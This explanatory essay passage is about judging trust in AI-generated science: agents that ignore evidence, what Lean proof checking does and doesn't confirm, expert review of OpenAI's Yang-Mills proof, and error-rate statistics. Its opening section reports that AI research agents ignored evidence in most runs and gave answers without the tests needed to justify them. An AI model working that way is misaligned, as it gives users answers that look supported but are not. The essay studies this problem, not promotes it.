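The agents ignored evidence in 82% of runs on the procedural tasks, where they often succeeded, and in 60% of runs on the detective tasks, where even the best of them scored below 60% on the hardest versions. Ignoring a result may do little harm when a procedure works anyway, so the overall figure of 68% probably overstates the problem. But this also means that a high success rate doesn't show that an agent uses its evidence.

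The labels are uncertain because Claude labelled some of its own runs, and because a model may use information that it leaves out of what it writes.

A correct answer doesn't show whether an agent did the test needed to justify it. Suppose an agent adds salt water to a sample and a white solid forms. The metal could be silver or lead. Adding ammonia would distinguish them, because the silver compound dissolves and the lead compound doesn't. A careless agent skips this step and always answers "silver". If 80% of the samples contain silver, it is right 80% of the time, while a careful agent that adds the ammonia might be right 98% of the time.

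If we consider both agents equally likely, one correct answer raises the chance that we have the careful one only from 50% to 55%, and ten in a row raise it to 88%. A single sample of lead would be far more informative, because the careless agent is certain to get it wrong. Which agent we have matters when it moves to a mine where most samples contain lead, much as the model that predicted planetary orbits failed when it had to predict forces.

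One success is also poor evidence that an agent will succeed again. On the hardest detective tasks, an agent's chance of succeeding in every attempt fell below 5% after four to six attempts. Better software around the model wouldn't fix this, according to Ríos-García and colleagues. The choice of software explained 1.5% of the variation in success that their statistical model accounted for, compared with 41.4% for the AI model's reasoning ability. Showing agents the first steps of a successful run also didn't help on the detective tasks, unless those steps contained nearly the whole solution.

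Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the process can't justify the knowledge these agents produce. That seems right, but an independent experiment can still justify a particular result. A laboratory can confirm that the sample contains silver even if the agent was careless, so the agent's reasoning matters for the samples that no one will test.

### What a proof checker confirms

In mathematics, the quality of an AI's reasoning matters even less, because a computer can check the finished proof. The best-known program for this is Lean. *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for R-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026) explains that Lean accepts a proof only if it can check every step mechanically against the definitions. Lean can also list every axiom the proof relies on, which exposes hidden assumptions. The list also shows whether the proof contains "sorry", the word mathematicians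 often use to fill a gap in unfinished work.

But Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives this example:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n: if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept it as a meaningful statement, but no proof of it will ever pass Lean's check.

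A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone defines a "golden number" as an even prime greater than 2. No such number exists, so Lean will accept a valid proof that every golden number is a perfect square, even though the theorem is worthless.

Checking the definitions can be a large job. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The author argues that the proof itself is the best evidence for the definitions. If they had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system couldn't have proved it. This is a good argument against omissions, but it doesn't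 help if the definitions let too much onto the list, because the theorem would then be easier to prove.

People also have to check that the Lean code covers the result they care about. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its theorems in October 2026, and in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

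Some suspicious definitions are harmless. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) examines an objection that some conditions are trivially true in the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that AI helped to prove in November 2026. A trivial condition could leave a theorem with no content if it were in the theorem's statement, but not if it were only in the middle of the proof, because Lean still checks that the final statement follows. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) mentions that Lean already had a statement of the Riemann hypothesis with "sorry" where the proof should be. Mathematicians could therefore inspect the statement separately from any proof.

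Lean can have bugs. One in 2026 affected its soundness, the guarantee that it never accepts a false proof. Checking a proof with several programs reduces this risk, as long as they don't share the bug. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) cites records of six programs accepting the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### The Yang–Mills proof

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. They often replace space and time with a grid of points, which makes the theory easier to handle. A proof has to show that the grid version approaches a sensible limit as the gaps between points shrink to zero.

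OpenAI announced such a proof in October 2026, with a version in Lean, and gave it to a committee of five experts to assess: David Gross (chair), Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe was an obvious choice because he and Witten had written the Millennium Prize description of the problem, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*. The prize problem also requires a proof of a *mass gap*, meaning that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, and this part is still open.

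The proof runs to 1,147 pages (Lausson, 2026, *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »*). The committee didn't have to find every possible error by hand, because Lean had checked the formal version. The hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced" (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

| Question | Who or what settled it | Result |
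|---|---|---|
| Does the theorem follow from its definitions? | Lean | Yes |
| Is the theorem strong enough to be about Yang–Mills theory? | The committee | Not at first. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. |
| Does OpenAI properly credit the earlier work it builds on? | The committee | No |

The committee also compared the definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and compared the Lean version with the written proof, as Douglas and colleagues had explained in a statement earlier in November.

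A simpler theory shows how a theorem about Yang–Mills theory could be too weak. Physicists have lists of axioms that a quantum field theory should satisfy. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, had used Lean to prove that a "free" theory, in which particles never interact, satisfies one such list. Proving only that some theory satisfies these axioms would therefore establish nothing about the strong force. OpenAI's first theorem was much closer to the target, since the committee called it only "a bit too weak". But Lean could not detect the gap, because the theorem was valid.

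Lean also can't check whether a proof credits the earlier work it builds on. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) notes that OpenAI's construction builds in part on work from the 1980s by Balaban, who studied how the theory behaves as the grid becomes finer.

The way the assessment was run also drew criticism. Nine mathematicians asked OpenAI to publish the proof without delay (Lausson, 2026, *« Aucune raison scientifique de retarder » la preuve*), but the committee held it back until it had checked it. The committee still thinks a short delay is useful, citing the weak first theorem and the missing credit, but it accepts that a group like itself shouldn't set its own rules for delays. On 25 November, it released all the remaining material it had from OpenAI, marking each item as unassessed. Anyone can now repeat the five experts'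 checks, which helps because OpenAI had chosen those experts.

The experts could do this work because they could compare the definitions with an idea of Yang–Mills theory that physicists already shared. Even so, a proof settles only what follows from the definitions. *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (2026), which used Lean to check its own mathematics, warns that much more than the logic can go wrong in physics. A well-defined theory can still be false about nature, and physicists need experiments to find out whether it is.

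### From checked cases to the rest

People who have seen a model pass many checks will want to know how far to trust its unchecked answers. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 of a model's predictions and finds no errors. The model could still have an error rate above zero, since a model that is wrong 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 checks without a mistake. To find the highest error rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians look for the rate p at which n checks would find nothing only 5% of the time:

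(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If 100 checks find no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. A single error in 100 checks raises that limit to 4.7%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 checks without an error.

This calculation assumes that the laboratory drew the 100 predictions at random from the ones it wants to know about. Lotz and Wenzel compare this to validating a laboratory instrument. Once technicians have validated an instrument against reference samples, they don't recheck it at every use, but this works only if the task stays the same and the reference samples are representative. An AI research agent receives a different task each time, and Lotz and Wenzel say that how to validate one is an open question.

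The cases that people can check are rarely a random sample. Laboratories prefer cheap experiments and test the predictions that look most promising. Models also have the most training data on proteins that are easy to measure. A protein model might, for example, be wrong about 1% of proteins from familiar families and 20% of those from unfamiliar ones.

| | Error rate | Share of the checked proteins | Share of all the proteins |
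|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar families | 1% | 90% | 30% |
| Unfamiliar families | 20% | 10% | 70% |

From the checked proteins, the laboratory would estimate an error rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, but the rate for all the proteins is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.3%. Checking more proteins chosen the same way would make the laboratory more confident in the 2.9% estimate without correcting it.

If the laboratory knows the shares in the last column, it can correct for them by weighting its results, as in the second calculation. It needs enough checks in each group, and it must group the proteins by something that affects the error rate. Weighting can't help with a group that nobody has checked. Chemistry models that predicted familiar materials well did badly on large molecules unlike their training data, and no number of checks on familiar materials would have revealed this.

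Some predictions are impossible to check at present, whatever the budget. Suppose the laboratory can measure 80% of the proteins it cares about, checks the model's predictions for 100 of those chosen at random, and finds no errors. It can then be 95% confident that the model is wrong about fewer than 3% of the proteins it can measure. But this sample puts no limit on the error rate for the other 20%. If the model were wrong about all of them, its overall error rate could be as high as 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 100% = 22.4%.
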